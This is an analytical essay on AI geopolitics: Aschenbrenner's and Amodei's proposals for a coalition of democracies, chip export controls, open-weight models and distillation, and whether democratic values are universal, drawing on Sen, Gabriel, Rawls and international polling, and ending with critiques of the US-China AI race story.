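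Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already made a similar case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024 that includes a chapter called "The Free World Must Prevail". He thought it plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Companies could then run millions of automated researchers, which might compress a decade of progress into a year or less and produce systems far more capable than people. Like Amodei, he drew on the events of 1991, in his case the Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition destroyed a large Iraqi army with few losses of its own because its technology was a generation or more ahead. He expected a lead of a year or two in superhuman AI, or perhaps less, to be just as decisive.

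Aschenbrenner took China's chances more seriously than many Americans did at the time. He thought China could build power plants faster than the United States and could steal the research secrets that American laboratories were failing to protect, so he put security ahead of almost everything else. He also objected to building the largest data centres in Middle Eastern dictatorships, which might seize them or pass on their technology. He argued that a comfortable lead would also make AI safer. If two countries are level, neither can stop to fix a dangerous system without falling behind, but a country two years ahead could spend some of that time on safety and still be first.

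Aschenbrenner proposed that a small group of democracies build superhuman AI together and share its peaceful benefits with a much larger group of countries, including some that were not democracies, if they agreed not to build their own. Like Amodei, he compared this offer to Atoms for Peace. Amodei's plan has much the same structure, but Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge of building superhuman AI by about 2027 or 2028, in a national project like the one that built the atomic bomb. He trusted the American constitution and military chain of command to keep that power in check. His argument therefore depends far more on trusting the government than Amodei's does, since Amodei wants companies and the government to check each other. Aschenbrenner also used "free world" more literally than was usual in the Cold War, when the phrase covered several dictatorships allied with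 Washington.

### What Amodei changed in 2026

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that companies in democracies need time to make powerful AI safe, but that authoritarian countries may overtake them if they slow down. He proposed withholding chips and chip-making machines from the autocracies for a few years, to give democracies a buffer they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. He thought China was several years behind the United States in mass-producing frontier chips, and that companies would probably build powerful AI within those years. By September he was calling for the leading companies to slow down together.

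He also became more worried about democracies. When he ranked the groups that might use AI to seize power, he put the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of other autocracies and of AI companies such as his own. He wanted limits on what democratic governments could do with AI and an international taboo against the worst uses by anyone. The 2024 version of the strategy included none of this and treated democratic control mainly as the solution.

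Amodei describes the coalition most fully in his June 2026 essay. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate rules on AI's dangers, share its economic and medical benefits, and defend each other with and against AI. They would also refuse to use AI for repression and help each other if automation caused mass unemployment. To join, a country would have to reject "AI-powered tyranny" and have safeguards like those Amodei had proposed for the United States, including a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home. Each member would keep "full authority over its own affairs".

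The coalition would start with democracies that already agreed with each other and gradually admit countries that were "less naturally aligned" but ready to meet its standards. Amodei hoped the whole world would eventually join. Membership would therefore depend more on how a government uses AI than on how it came to power. A monarchy without elections could in principle qualify if it gave up AI surveillance of its critics and put its autonomous weapons under independent control. Amodei made the same concession about the plan's purpose, writing that the most powerful nations should be democracies "or at least" that strong protections against AI repression should exist.

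These conditions are stricter than OpenAI's. Chris Lehane's tiers of March 2025 depended mostly on whether a country signed up to democratic principles and kept American chips away from China, whereas Amodei's conditions limit what a government can do to its own citizens. They are easier to defend as a universal standard, because a Chinese or Saudi dissident has at least as much reason to want them as an American does. But Amodei didn't say who would check whether members met them, and the United States would be the most difficult case. He was still urging American lawmakers to adopt several of the safeguards, such as a ban on the government buying bulk data about Americans for surveillance, which he said was legal. If the founding members applied the standard to applicants before meeting it themselves, other countries could reasonably call it an American rule for everyone else.

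Amodei's June essay leaves out parts of the 2024 plan. It does not use the words "entente", "Atoms for Peace" or "1991", and it drops the stick but keeps mutual defence. Amodei no longer asks countries to support a strategy to promote democracy in exchange for benefits, and he no longer proposes sending uncensored AI to dissidents. Without those two elements, an autocrat might find the offer easier to accept, which makes it more plausible that the coalition could grow.

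Amodei's policy on chips became tougher, however. In 2024 he proposed that the coalition block or delay adversaries' access to them. In June 2026 he wrote of sharing the supply chain within the coalition and "denying it to those outside it", and of making the disadvantages of staying outside clear. His more detailed plan mentions only adversaries, so he may not have meant to cut off neutral countries. This matters for a country like Brazil or India, which may not want to help China or join an American-led bloc. Joining is a real choice for such a country if the coalition would sell it chips anyway. Otherwise the offer is closer to an ultimatum.

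### Six possible American strategies

Amodei's plan is one of several that the United States could follow. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a RAND paper, argued that Washington had plans for AI technology but no comprehensive strategy for the changes that AI would cause, and described six "archetypal" strategies to help it form one. A summary by ChatGPT, which Pascal, in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*, published in a newsletter, lists them as follows, though a chatbot's paraphrase may not match RAND's wording:

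- keep the lead in frontier models and chips, and develop them responsibly;
- spread AI quickly through the American economy;
- make the United States the hub of the world's AI networks, including chips, cloud services and data centres;
- make AI safe at home through testing, licensing and the ability to respond quickly to accidents;
- share the benefits among Americans;
- share the benefits with the rest of the world.

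Amodei would start with the lead in models and chips, and he also wants domestic safety rules and shared benefits. OpenAI's plan for other countries to build on "democratic rails" is closer to making the United States the world's hub. The plan for the American economy fits Amodei's least well, because it assumes that a country wins by using AI well rather than by inventing it first. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* takes this view and describes the competition with China as a "diffusion marathon" rather than a sprint to a finish line. Mazarr held a similar view. According to RAND's *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power* (2026), he thought the leading countries would need to build up AI skills, reform their institutions and widen opportunity, as well as have the best models.

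Economic history gives this view some support, since countries have often grown rich from technologies that others invented. Amodei could reply that people had to learn how to use earlier inventions, whereas powerful AI could work out how to apply itself. That may be right for software and research, but factories, hospitals and armies change more slowly. In his 2024 essay, Amodei was less confident about economic growth than about medicine, because people and institutions could hold growth back.

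### Spreading American AI or withholding it

By 2026 Amodei was openly disagreeing with much of his industry. Many executives and officials wanted to spread the American AI stack as widely as possible. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argued that the nation that led in deploying computing power worldwide would have leverage over the rules for using it and could crowd out Chinese technology. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, by the consultancy American Global Strategies, made a similar argument and quoted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards".

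Nvidia has applied this reasoning to China itself, where it would make a lot of money from chip sales. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure because they had cost Nvidia much of its Chinese market and encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. On this view, Chinese developers who use American chips write software for them, which keeps the world's standards American, and the profits from sales pay for the next generation of chips.

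Amodei rejected all of this. In January he compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings. In reply to Nvidia's argument, he wrote that China is determined to build its own chip industry whatever the United States does, so sales would not make it dependent and would only give it a "big boost" in the years that mattered most. The disagreement is partly about the facts, since Huang thinks that controls speed up China's chip industry and Amodei thinks China is already going as fast as it can. They also differ about what kind of technology AI is. If it is mainly a commercial technology, market share matters and a few years' delay doesn't. If Amodei is right about powerful AI, the delay matters far more than market share.

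*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay published on Kritik Bakis, identified another disagreement. People who put frontier innovation first assume that each breakthrough makes the next one easier and is hard for others to copy, while people who want to spread American systems often assume the opposite. If rivals can copy a breakthrough within months, the United States gains more by selling its systems while they are still ahead, but if breakthroughs compound, it gains more by guarding them. The essay recommended policies that would work reasonably well in either case.

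Amodei's disagreement with OpenAI is narrower. Both want strict export controls against China and want to share AI with friendly countries. They differ about countries that fall between these two groups and about how fast to move. OpenAI has agreed to build in the United Arab Emirates, whereas Amodei urged caution about very large data centres in countries with weak legal protections, because a government could seize the building and use the AI inside it. He also noted that such projects could help democracies compete with China, particularly if companies from democracies kept control of them. RAND described the Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025 as an attempt to keep the lead, manage security risks and still let useful technology spread. The Trump administration withdrew the rule within months.

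Countries that get their AI from abroad may see less difference between the two camps. Chatham House criticized the American approach in *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025). Members of Amodei's coalition would be more than customers, since they would share the supply chain and coordinate the rules. Still, most of the valuable technology would be under American control at the start, and new members would join on terms that others had already set.

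### Open-weight models

In July 2026 the debate turned to open-weight models. Reports suggested that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese ones. Many technology companies signed a letter supporting open weights, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Meta had long been the best-known American defender of open models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that closing models would not keep them from China, because a determined state could steal files that fit on a thumb drive. Closing them, he argued, would only put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage.

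Amodei replied in a statement on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a "public good". He argued that a ban would do nothing about his main fear, an authoritarian government with better AI than the United States, because China might train the most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army and security services. Nor would a ban stop terrorists and criminals, who are unlikely to be among the legitimate American businesses it would restrict. He asked for tighter controls on chips and smuggling, action against industrial-scale "distillation", and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

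Amodei agreed with the letter's signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a vaccine would take years to develop and distribute. The signatories may have the better case for software, because a defender can often use a model to find and repair a flaw before anyone exploits it. Amodei wanted to settle the question with tests, but these would affect some developers more than others. After a bad result, a company with a closed model can add filters and monitor its users, while the developer of an open model can do neither once someone has downloaded it. This is a reason to test open models before release, though it might also make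 their developers suspect that a neutral rule would favour Anthropic.

Distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, matters more for the strategy as a whole. It takes far less computing power than training from scratch. Amodei wrote that it could bring Chinese models to "within a few months" of the American frontier, though not past it. In January he had put China several years behind in making advanced chips. Together, these claims suggest that a lead of several years in chipmaking may shrink to a few months in models.

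Chip controls could still be worthwhile, because the number of chips also determines how many copies of a model a country can run and how fast it can do research. But distillation makes it harder to share AI while keeping a lead. An outsider can distil any model it can query often enough, so every country or company with access to the coalition's best models is also a possible way for China to copy them. Limiting access would help protect the lead but make the coalition less attractive to new members. Giving away the products of AI, such as drugs and better crops, would avoid this problem but leave the recipients without powerful AI of their own.

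## The case that democratic values belong to everyone

Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join his coalition, and OpenAI wants most countries to build on American systems. Both plans are easier to defend if democratic values are good for people everywhere, including people whose governments reject them. Otherwise, by sharing its chips and models, the coalition would only be spreading its own preferences. Some defenders of universal democratic values claim that nearly everyone already accepts them, which pollsters can check. Others claim that everyone has good reason to accept them, whether or not they do now. The second claim is harder to test but matters more.

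### What Sen meant by "universal"

Amartya Sen, an Indian economist who won the Nobel Prize in 1998, defended the claim that people everywhere have reason to value democracy. In *Democracy as a Universal Value*, Sen (1999) pointed out that if a value needed everyone's consent to count as universal, there might be no universal values, since somebody has objected to almost everything. He proposed instead that a value is universal if "people anywhere may have reason to see it as valuable". When Gandhi called non-violence a universal value, he meant that people had good reason to practise it, though he knew that most didn't.

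Sen did not identify democracy with majority rule. He included voting and respect for election results, but also civil liberties, legal rights, free discussion and uncensored news. He thought democracy was valuable in three ways:

- It has intrinsic value, because taking part in political life is part of living well. Someone whom the government shuts out of politics has lost something even if it runs the country competently.
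- It has instrumental value, because governments pay more attention to people who can vote them out, criticise them or protest.
- It has constructive value, because people work out what they need and what they care about by discussing it with each other.

Sen's best-known evidence for democracy's instrumental value is his claim that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Almost 30 million people died in China's famine of 1958–61, and the government kept its disastrous policies for three years, with no opposition party or free newspaper to attack them. India had famines until the end of British rule but none after it became a democracy. Critics have since pointed to deaths from hunger in democracies, such as Malawi in 2002, so the claim depends partly on what counts as "substantial". The mechanism is still plausible, because a government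 would rather provide relief than lose an election.

The constructive value matters most for AI because developers train models on people's preferences. Sen argued that we cannot take preferences as given without asking whether people were free to discuss them. His example was the Indian state of Kerala, where the fertility rate fell without coercion to 1.7 children per woman, below China's 1.9, partly because people had debated the effects of large families. If a developer trained a model on the opinions of people who had only ever read censored news, it would partly be aligning the model to the censor's views. And if millions of people form their opinions by talking to chatbots, the developer is influencing the preferences it later measures.

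A claim about what people have reason to value can be abused. A company in California could say that Saudis would approve of democracy if they thought about it properly, and train its model to push them towards that view. But this conflicts with Sen's account of democracy, since people who have been manipulated into a view haven't reached it through free discussion. Sen's account would support a chatbot that gave a Saudi user the arguments on each side, including those the government suppresses, and left the conclusion to the user.

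As a practical test, Sen also asked whether people keep democracy once they have it. During India's "emergency" of the mid-1970s, the government suspended basic rights and argued that poor people cared more about economic needs than rights. When it called an election fought mainly on that issue, one of the poorest electorates in the world voted it out. More generally, Sen thought support for democracy had grown as it spread.

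Sen wrote near the high point of that trend. According to V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026*, democracy is back to 1978 levels for the average person worldwide. That measure gives populous countries such as India more weight. If every country counts equally, the quality of democracy has been remarkably stable since the early 1990s, according to *The global development of value orientations, political support and democracy*. Neither trend directly refutes Sen's claim that people value democracy once they have it, since leaders can weaken courts and newspapers without voters' approval. But voters have re-elected some of the leaders who did so, which makes the claim less secure than it looked in 1999.

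### Living with disagreement

People can also defend democracy without agreeing on what makes a good life. Suppose a Catholic nurse and a secular doctor disagree about assisted dying, and neither expects to persuade the other. Both might still accept a law passed by a fairly elected parliament if they can campaign against it and try to reverse it later. An AI system could support this process by explaining the arguments, correcting factual errors and helping either of them write to a newspaper, and its developer wouldn't have to decide whether assisted dying is wrong.

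Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, applied similar reasoning to alignment. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he argued that the main task is to find principles that people with different beliefs could all regard as fair, rather than to find the true moral theory and put it into machines. He drew on the American philosopher John Rawls, who thought that reasonable people in a free society will always disagree about morality and religion. Gabriel argued that even someone who had found the true theory could not convince everyone else by evidence and argument alone, so building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on them.

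One option is to align AI with whatever principles of justice each society accepts. OpenAI comes close to this when it offers partner countries a version of ChatGPT adapted to their culture. Gabriel thought aligning AI this way could be only part of the answer, because some oppressive practices have wide support where they occur, and societies that are not oppressive still come into conflict over what is right. He also doubted that developers could divide advanced AI neatly by country. Governments have altered how the internet works on their territory, but its basic design still affects everyone who uses it.

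Gabriel described three ways to find principles that apply more widely. The first looks for what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on a principle for different reasons. Human rights are the obvious candidate. A Muslim, a Confucian and an atheist may all oppose torture without agreeing on why it is wrong, and scholars have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. Gabriel noted that rights not to be harmed have wide support but give an AI system little guidance beyond avoiding harm, while rights to food, housing or health care would give it more guidance but have much less support. He also noted that human rights law mainly governs how states treat people, so developers would have to work out what it requires of a chatbot.

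Agreement on wording may also conceal disagreement. Gabriel cited a review by Anna Jobin and colleagues, who found that 84 sets of AI guidelines converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the guidelines differed over what these words meant and whom they applied to, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were underrepresented among the writers. For both reasons, Gabriel thought it might be premature to speak of an overlapping consensus on AI.

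Another route is to ask what rules people would choose if they didn't know who they would be, which Rawls called the "veil of ignorance". Gabriel thought people in this position would want AI to be safe and would probably want humans to keep some control over it. They might also oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose, and a strong version of this principle would require AI to benefit the world's poorest people most. This reasoning would be a problem for Amodei's 2024 plan. People who might turn out to be sick children in a country outside the coalition would be unlikely to choose a rule that made their medicine depend on their government's foreign policy.

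The last route is to combine people's opinions, for example by voting. A vote treats everyone as equal, and people who have taken part have more reason to accept the result than if a company had announced it. But the way the votes are counted can matter as much as the opinions. Suppose three equally large groups vote on what a chatbot should do when users ask about abortion. It could refuse to answer, summarise both sides or give its own opinion. One group prefers them in that order. A second prefers a summary, then an opinion, then refusal, and a third prefers an opinion, then refusal, then a summary. Two-thirds of voters prefer refusal to a summary, two-thirds prefer a summary to an opinion, and two-thirds prefer an opinion to refusal. Every option loses to another one, so if people vote on two options at a time, the result depends on the order of the votes.

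The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that problems of this kind affect every method of combining rankings that meets a few mild conditions. Gabriel thought voting could still be useful, with people using public debate to compare proposals and support the ones that held up best. But a vote needs an electorate, and the users of a global chatbot don't form one. Several organisations have tried to solve this by convening samples of the public.

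The argument from disagreement shows that a developer can leave many moral questions open, but it doesn't make democracy neutral. Democracy assumes that everyone's vote should count equally and that no religion or party has a right to rule, and some people reject this. A cleric who believes that God has settled the law will not think a fair vote can change it. Defenders of democracy can answer that he would give up less under their system than they would under his, because in a democracy he can still preach, organise and vote. I think that is a good reply, but it is an argument for democratic values, so it doesn't show that democracy is neutral.

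### Three readings of "democratic values"

How universal democratic values are depends on how much the phrase includes. On a minimal reading, it means basic human rights, such as freedom from torture, slavery and imprisonment without trial. On a procedural reading, it also includes free elections, free expression, equal political rights and courts that can restrain the government. On a national reading, it means the institutions and culture of a particular democracy, usually the United States in debates about AI.

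The minimal reading has the best claim to be universal. Governments that torture people usually deny it, which suggests they don't expect to convince others that torture is acceptable. An AI system that followed this reading would refuse to help any government, elected or not, find a journalist it planned to torture. When the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, no country voted against it, though eight abstained, including the Soviet Union, South Africa and Saudi Arabia. But the Declaration goes beyond the minimal reading's protection from violence, since it also says that governments should get their authority from genuine elections with equal votes.

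The procedural reading is harder to defend as universal, because many governments reject it in practice and some reject it in principle. It also requires more of an AI system, since an assistant that followed it would explain how to start an opposition party in a one-party state. The case for it rests on Sen's reasons and the argument from disagreement, not on any existing agreement between governments.

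The national reading is the weakest. Germany bans some Nazi propaganda that American law protects, and Britain has a king and an unelected second chamber, yet all three countries are democracies. Sen's argument doesn't favour any of these arrangements over the others. A model that treated American free-speech law as the democratic standard would be treating a law passed by Germany's own parliament as undemocratic. OpenAI's 2025 list of democratic values began with a free market, but Sen did not include one in his definition of democracy, so a person could accept his argument and still vote for public ownership of AI companies.

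Many Americans don't think their own system is a model either. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey, 24% said American democracy was a good example for other countries to follow, 68% said it used to be but had not been in recent years, and 7% said it never had been. Respondents were judging how American democracy works now, and people can be critical of that because they care about democracy.

Advocates of the national reading can easily rely on evidence that supports only the other two. Almost nobody wants to be tortured, which is a good reason to stop AI companies from helping torturers but not a reason for Kenya's schools to run on an American company's model. To justify using the American model, an advocate would have to show that it protects Kenyans' rights better than the alternatives, including one that Kenyans ran themselves.

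### What people mean by democracy, and whether they want it

Widespread support for "democracy" would prove little if people in different countries meant different things by the word. Chu, Williamson and Yeung tested this in *People Consistently View Elections and Civil Liberties as Key Components of Democracy* (*Science*, 2024), with 6,150 people in Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States. In conjoint experiments, participants judged invented countries whose features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected the judgement without relying on people to explain their own definitions. In all six countries, free and fair elections and civil liberties did most to make a country seem democratic.

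The researchers included Egypt and Thailand to see whether authoritarian governments had persuaded people to define democracy differently. They found little evidence of this, according to the University of Oxford's *New study reveals global consensus on what democracy means* (2024). The study covered only six countries, and China was not among them. Still, it is the best evidence against the idea that "democracy" is just a Western word that other people define in their own ways.

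How many people say they want democracy depends a lot on how pollsters ask. The World Values Survey, the largest academic survey of its kind, has asked since 1995 whether various political systems would be good or bad for the respondent's country. Democracy Digest's *Rift in democratic attitudes opening up across the world* describes one wave, combined with a similar European survey, in which only about a tenth of respondents called "having a democratic political system" bad. But nearly a quarter thought "having the army rule" would be good, and more than two-fifths approved of "a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections". Another summary, covering 77 countries, put support for a strong leader at 52%, so the figure probably depends on which countries the analyst includes. These figures predate the survey's eighth wave, which began in January 2024 and was due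 to continue into 2026.

Pew Research Center surveyed almost 31,000 people in 24 countries in spring 2023. In its report, *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* (2024), the median share across countries who thought rule by elected representatives would be a good way to govern was 77%. The median was 26% for a strong leader who could decide "without interference from parliament or the courts" and 15% for military rule. But Re: Russia, a political analysis website, pointed out that the sample left out clear autocracies. Support for a strong leader was also much higher in some of the poorer countries. In India it reached 67%, up from 55% in 2017, according to The Wire's *India Leads in Support for Autocracy, Military Rule Among Surveyed Nations*. Sen had used Indian voters as his main example of poor people defending their liberties.

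African surveys are useful because their questions are more specific. *Africans want elections but don't trust electoral management bodies* (Malephane, Appiah and Sunderland, 2026) reports on 50,961 face-to-face interviews that the research network Afrobarometer carried out in 38 countries in 2024 and 2025. Interviewers asked people to choose between the statement that "we should choose our leaders in this country through regular, open, and honest elections" and the statement that elections sometimes produce bad results, so the country should adopt other methods. On average, 74% chose elections, and a majority did so in every country. When interviewers asked about a system in which "elections and Parliament are abolished so that the president can decide everything", 79% disapproved. However, in the 29 countries with comparable data, support for elections fell from 83% to 75% in a decade.

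The Kenyan answers show how much the wording matters. About half of Kenyans told Pew in 2023 that a strong leader free from interference by parliament or the courts would be a good way to govern. A year or two later, 91% told Afrobarometer that they disapproved of abolishing elections and parliament. Opinion may have changed, but the questions also describe different kinds of government. A president who ignores judges can still lose the next election, and many people seem to want a powerful leader they can remove.

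Opposition to military rule is also conditional in parts of Africa. *African insights 2024* (2024) reported that 66% of people in 39 countries rejected it in Afrobarometer's previous round. Yet about half would tolerate the army stepping in if elected leaders abused their power, according to Bah's *76% of Gambians disapprove military coups*. In South Africa, fewer than half opposed military rule in 2025. Some of these people may see a coup as a way to get rid of a corrupt government and return to elections, though soldiers who take power often keep it.

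Latin American opinion follows a similar pattern. In Americas Quarterly's *Support for Democracy—but also Strongmen—Is Rising in Latin America* (2026), the political scientist Noam Lupu reported that 65% of Latin Americans think democracy is better than any other form of government, up six points from 2023. His team's 2026 survey included 25,282 interviews in 21 nations of the Americas. But support for democracy barely correlated with answers to seven questions about democratic norms. Support for democracy rose seven points in El Salvador, which also has the region's strongest support for an elected president who can act without obstacles.

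So elections are the part of the procedural reading with the widest support. People are less attached to the courts, legislatures and minority rights that limit the winners. This is awkward for the coalition's advocates, because the safeguards Amodei proposes, such as independent control over autonomous weapons, are mostly limits on elected governments. The case for these safeguards can still be good, but it has to rest on reasons, such as the danger that a leader with powerful AI could cancel the next election, more than on existing public opinion.

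Polling also gives reason to doubt that rich Western countries are the most committed to democracy. Lupu's team asked people in 20 countries to choose between a system that guaranteed fair elections and one that guaranteed income and basic services. Haitians were the most likely to choose elections, at 84%, while Americans and Canadians were the least likely, at 46% and 35%. Haitians may have doubted that any government would keep a promise of guaranteed income, but the result is still evidence against the view that poor people care about basic needs and only rich people care about voting.

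Chu, Williamson and Yeung later found in the six-country research that many people would give up elections to avoid living in a dangerous society, but not to become wealthier. That helps explain public support for the government in El Salvador, where crime has fallen sharply. It also suggests that an autocrat with good AI might win support by offering safety through surveillance.

People who agree about what democracy is may still want it for different reasons. In 62% of the 98 countries covered by Democracy Without Borders' *Survey* (2026), the most common answer about democracy's main purpose was improving living standards and well-being. Freely choosing the government came first in 10% of countries, and protecting individual rights and freedoms in 9%. The most common answer resembles Sen's instrumental reason for valuing democracy. Support based on this reason is less secure, because a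 government that stops improving people's lives may lose it. Lupu found that people who valued democracy for protecting their freedoms were more likely to reject censorship and one-party rule than people who valued it for economic growth.

The same survey found that people in China and Vietnam rated their countries' democratic life highly. Its report warned that such answers may reflect state-controlled information. Some respondents may also have been afraid to criticise the government, and others may have meant what they said. Nobody can tell from the answers alone which explanation applies, so developers have reason not to treat polls in censored countries as a reliable measure of what people there value.

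### Asian values, meritocracy and decent societies

Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, was the best-known opponent of universal democratic values in the 1990s. He held that East Asians, by whom he meant the people of Korea, Japan, China and Vietnam, had fundamentally different ideas of society and government from Westerners. Other defenders of "Asian values" said that Asians traditionally cared more about discipline than political freedom. The "Lee hypothesis", named after him, is the claim that authoritarian governments are better at producing economic growth, with Singapore and China as the main examples.

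Sen answered that the examples were selective. Botswana was a democracy with one of the fastest-growing economies in the world, and broader statistical studies found no clear relation between democracy and growth. China's growth since 1999 has made Lee's argument look stronger, but even a country that large is a single example, which is the kind of evidence Sen objected to.

He also thought the cultural argument got the history wrong. The Indian emperor Ashoka called for tolerance of minorities in the third century BC, while the Western thinkers Plato and Aquinas praised order and discipline. Confucius, whom Lee's supporters liked to cite, said a man serving a prince should tell the prince the truth even if it offended him. Sen argued that every large culture contains both authoritarian and liberal traditions, so no government can settle the question by announcing what its culture is.

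Two of the four countries on Lee's list, Japan and South Korea, are established democracies. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law, and parliament voted it down within hours and then impeached him. After an early election, the share of South Koreans satisfied with their democracy rose from 28% in 2025 to 61% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center. This would be hard to explain if Koreans mainly valued obedience. Even the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2025), where Chu works, published an article describing the six-country findings as shared ground for defending democracy in Asia.

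Daniel A. Bell, a Canadian political theorist, made a more careful argument that doesn't depend on a claim about Asian culture. In *The China Model* (2015), he defended "political meritocracy", in which people elect their local leaders but the state selects national leaders for their ability, using examinations and their records in lower posts. He thought voters tend to neglect people who can't vote, such as foreigners and future generations. He admitted that China falls well short of this ideal, partly because of corruption.

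Many people find part of this attractive. A median of 58% across Pew's 24 countries thought it would be good if experts made decisions instead of elected officials, and about eight in ten Indians agreed. But a majority of Indians also approved of representative democracy, so many apparently want expert advice without losing their vote. A harder problem for Bell is what happens when the selected leaders perform badly or change the examination to favour their friends. In a democracy, voters can remove a government they think is bad without first having to prove it.

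AI could make Bell's argument stronger. If an AI system could forecast the effects of a law better than any minister or voter, the instrumental case for elections would weaken, though somebody would still have to decide what the system was for. Sen's intrinsic and constructive reasons would still hold, because a person governed without her consent, even by an excellent machine, has lost her part in deciding how to live. Reasonable people disagree about how much that loss matters compared with better hospitals or safer streets, and surveys suggest that many would give up some of their say for safety.

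Rawls raised a different objection, about what democracies may demand of others. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he described "decent" societies that are not liberal democracies. A decent society doesn't attack its neighbours, protects basic human rights, and consults its members through groups that represent them, though it may reserve high office for followers of one religion. Rawls thought liberal states should accept such societies as equals and not press them to become liberal. He also thought liberal governments should not offer them subsidies to do so, but Amodei's 2024 plan relied on a similar incentive.

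Sen and Rawls can both be right. People in a decent society may have good reason to want free elections, and foreign governments may still have no right to pressure that society into holding them. For a coalition of democracies, this would mean asking members to meet the minimal reading and to give people some way to object. That is closer to Amodei's 2026 conditions than to his earlier plan. Few existing autocracies would qualify, because Rawls required governments to allow dissent and respond to it seriously. China and Saudi Arabia, for example, imprison dissidents.

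Rawls's rule covers relations between governments, so it doesn't settle how a chatbot should treat a citizen of a decent society who asks for help campaigning for free elections. Rawls expected such societies to tolerate dissent, so helping her would not obviously wrong her government. A coalition could therefore hold its members to the minimal reading while the models it shared followed the procedural one, though a government that disliked the result would probably ask for a different model.

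## The case that the target is American, not universal

People everywhere may have good reason to want free elections and free expression, but American companies and officials may mean something narrower when they call for democratic AI. Critics make three complaints, each of which could be true even if the others were false. The first is that companies promote the story of a contest with China because it wins them contracts and keeps regulators away. The second is that people who start by praising democratic values end by defending whatever the United States and its partners build. The third is that Americans disagree about what a democratic AI system should say, so other countries would be importing the views of whichever party holds the White House.

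### Who gains from the story

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, argued that the idea of a race between America and China for global dominance through AI was constructed and promoted almost entirely by people associated with the United States. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) likewise argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the companies racing to build human-level AI are mostly American and are racing each other.

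Ó hÉigeartaigh then worked with the journalist Yi-Ling Liu and others on a study of how the technology industry used the story, which Liu summarised in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026). She noted that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, is about using AI across Chinese industry and mentions neither superintelligence nor artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China says only that it will "explore development paths" for general AI, and the government has made no concerted effort to centralise the country's computing power, as a serious state project would require. Chinese developers have also raised less money. Zhipu AI, one of the leading ones, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.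 Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

This is good evidence against the claim that Beijing is racing to reach superintelligence first, which is the only claim Liu calls a "fiction". It is weaker evidence against the idea that the two countries are competing at all. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and a year later Xi Jinping told a study session to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. *Beyond the Space Race*, from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, therefore goes too far in tracing the idea of an AI race to Western winner-takes-all capitalism, especially since the Soviet Union, which wasn't capitalist, raced too.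 People can also fear permanent autocracy without believing in a race, because a government can use AI invented elsewhere to watch its citizens. But if China isn't racing, the United States has more time than Leopold Aschenbrenner assumed, and the case for hurrying is weaker.

Companies have benefited from the story of a race with China. The AI Now Institute, an American research group that criticises large technology companies, argued that it brings them government support and lets them describe any call for accountability as harmful to the nation. Opponents of a federal privacy law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and an AI accountability bill all used it. Transformer gives other examples. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies pull ahead. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz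 paid for a website warning that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2017, according to The New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch.

A company's motive to exaggerate the danger makes its warning weaker evidence, but the danger may still be real. Suppose an executive would warn about China 90% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it weren't. Someone who had thought the danger as likely as not should raise her estimate only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%, after hearing the warning. She would learn much more from people who have no stake in the answer, or from Chinese budgets and chip purchases.

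A company's commercial motive is also a reason to check whether the remedies it proposes follow from the danger it describes. OpenAI told the White House that competition with China was a reason to let AI companies train on copyrighted work. Even if China is as dangerous as OpenAI says, Congress could pay authors out of public funds and leave the companies just as free to compete.

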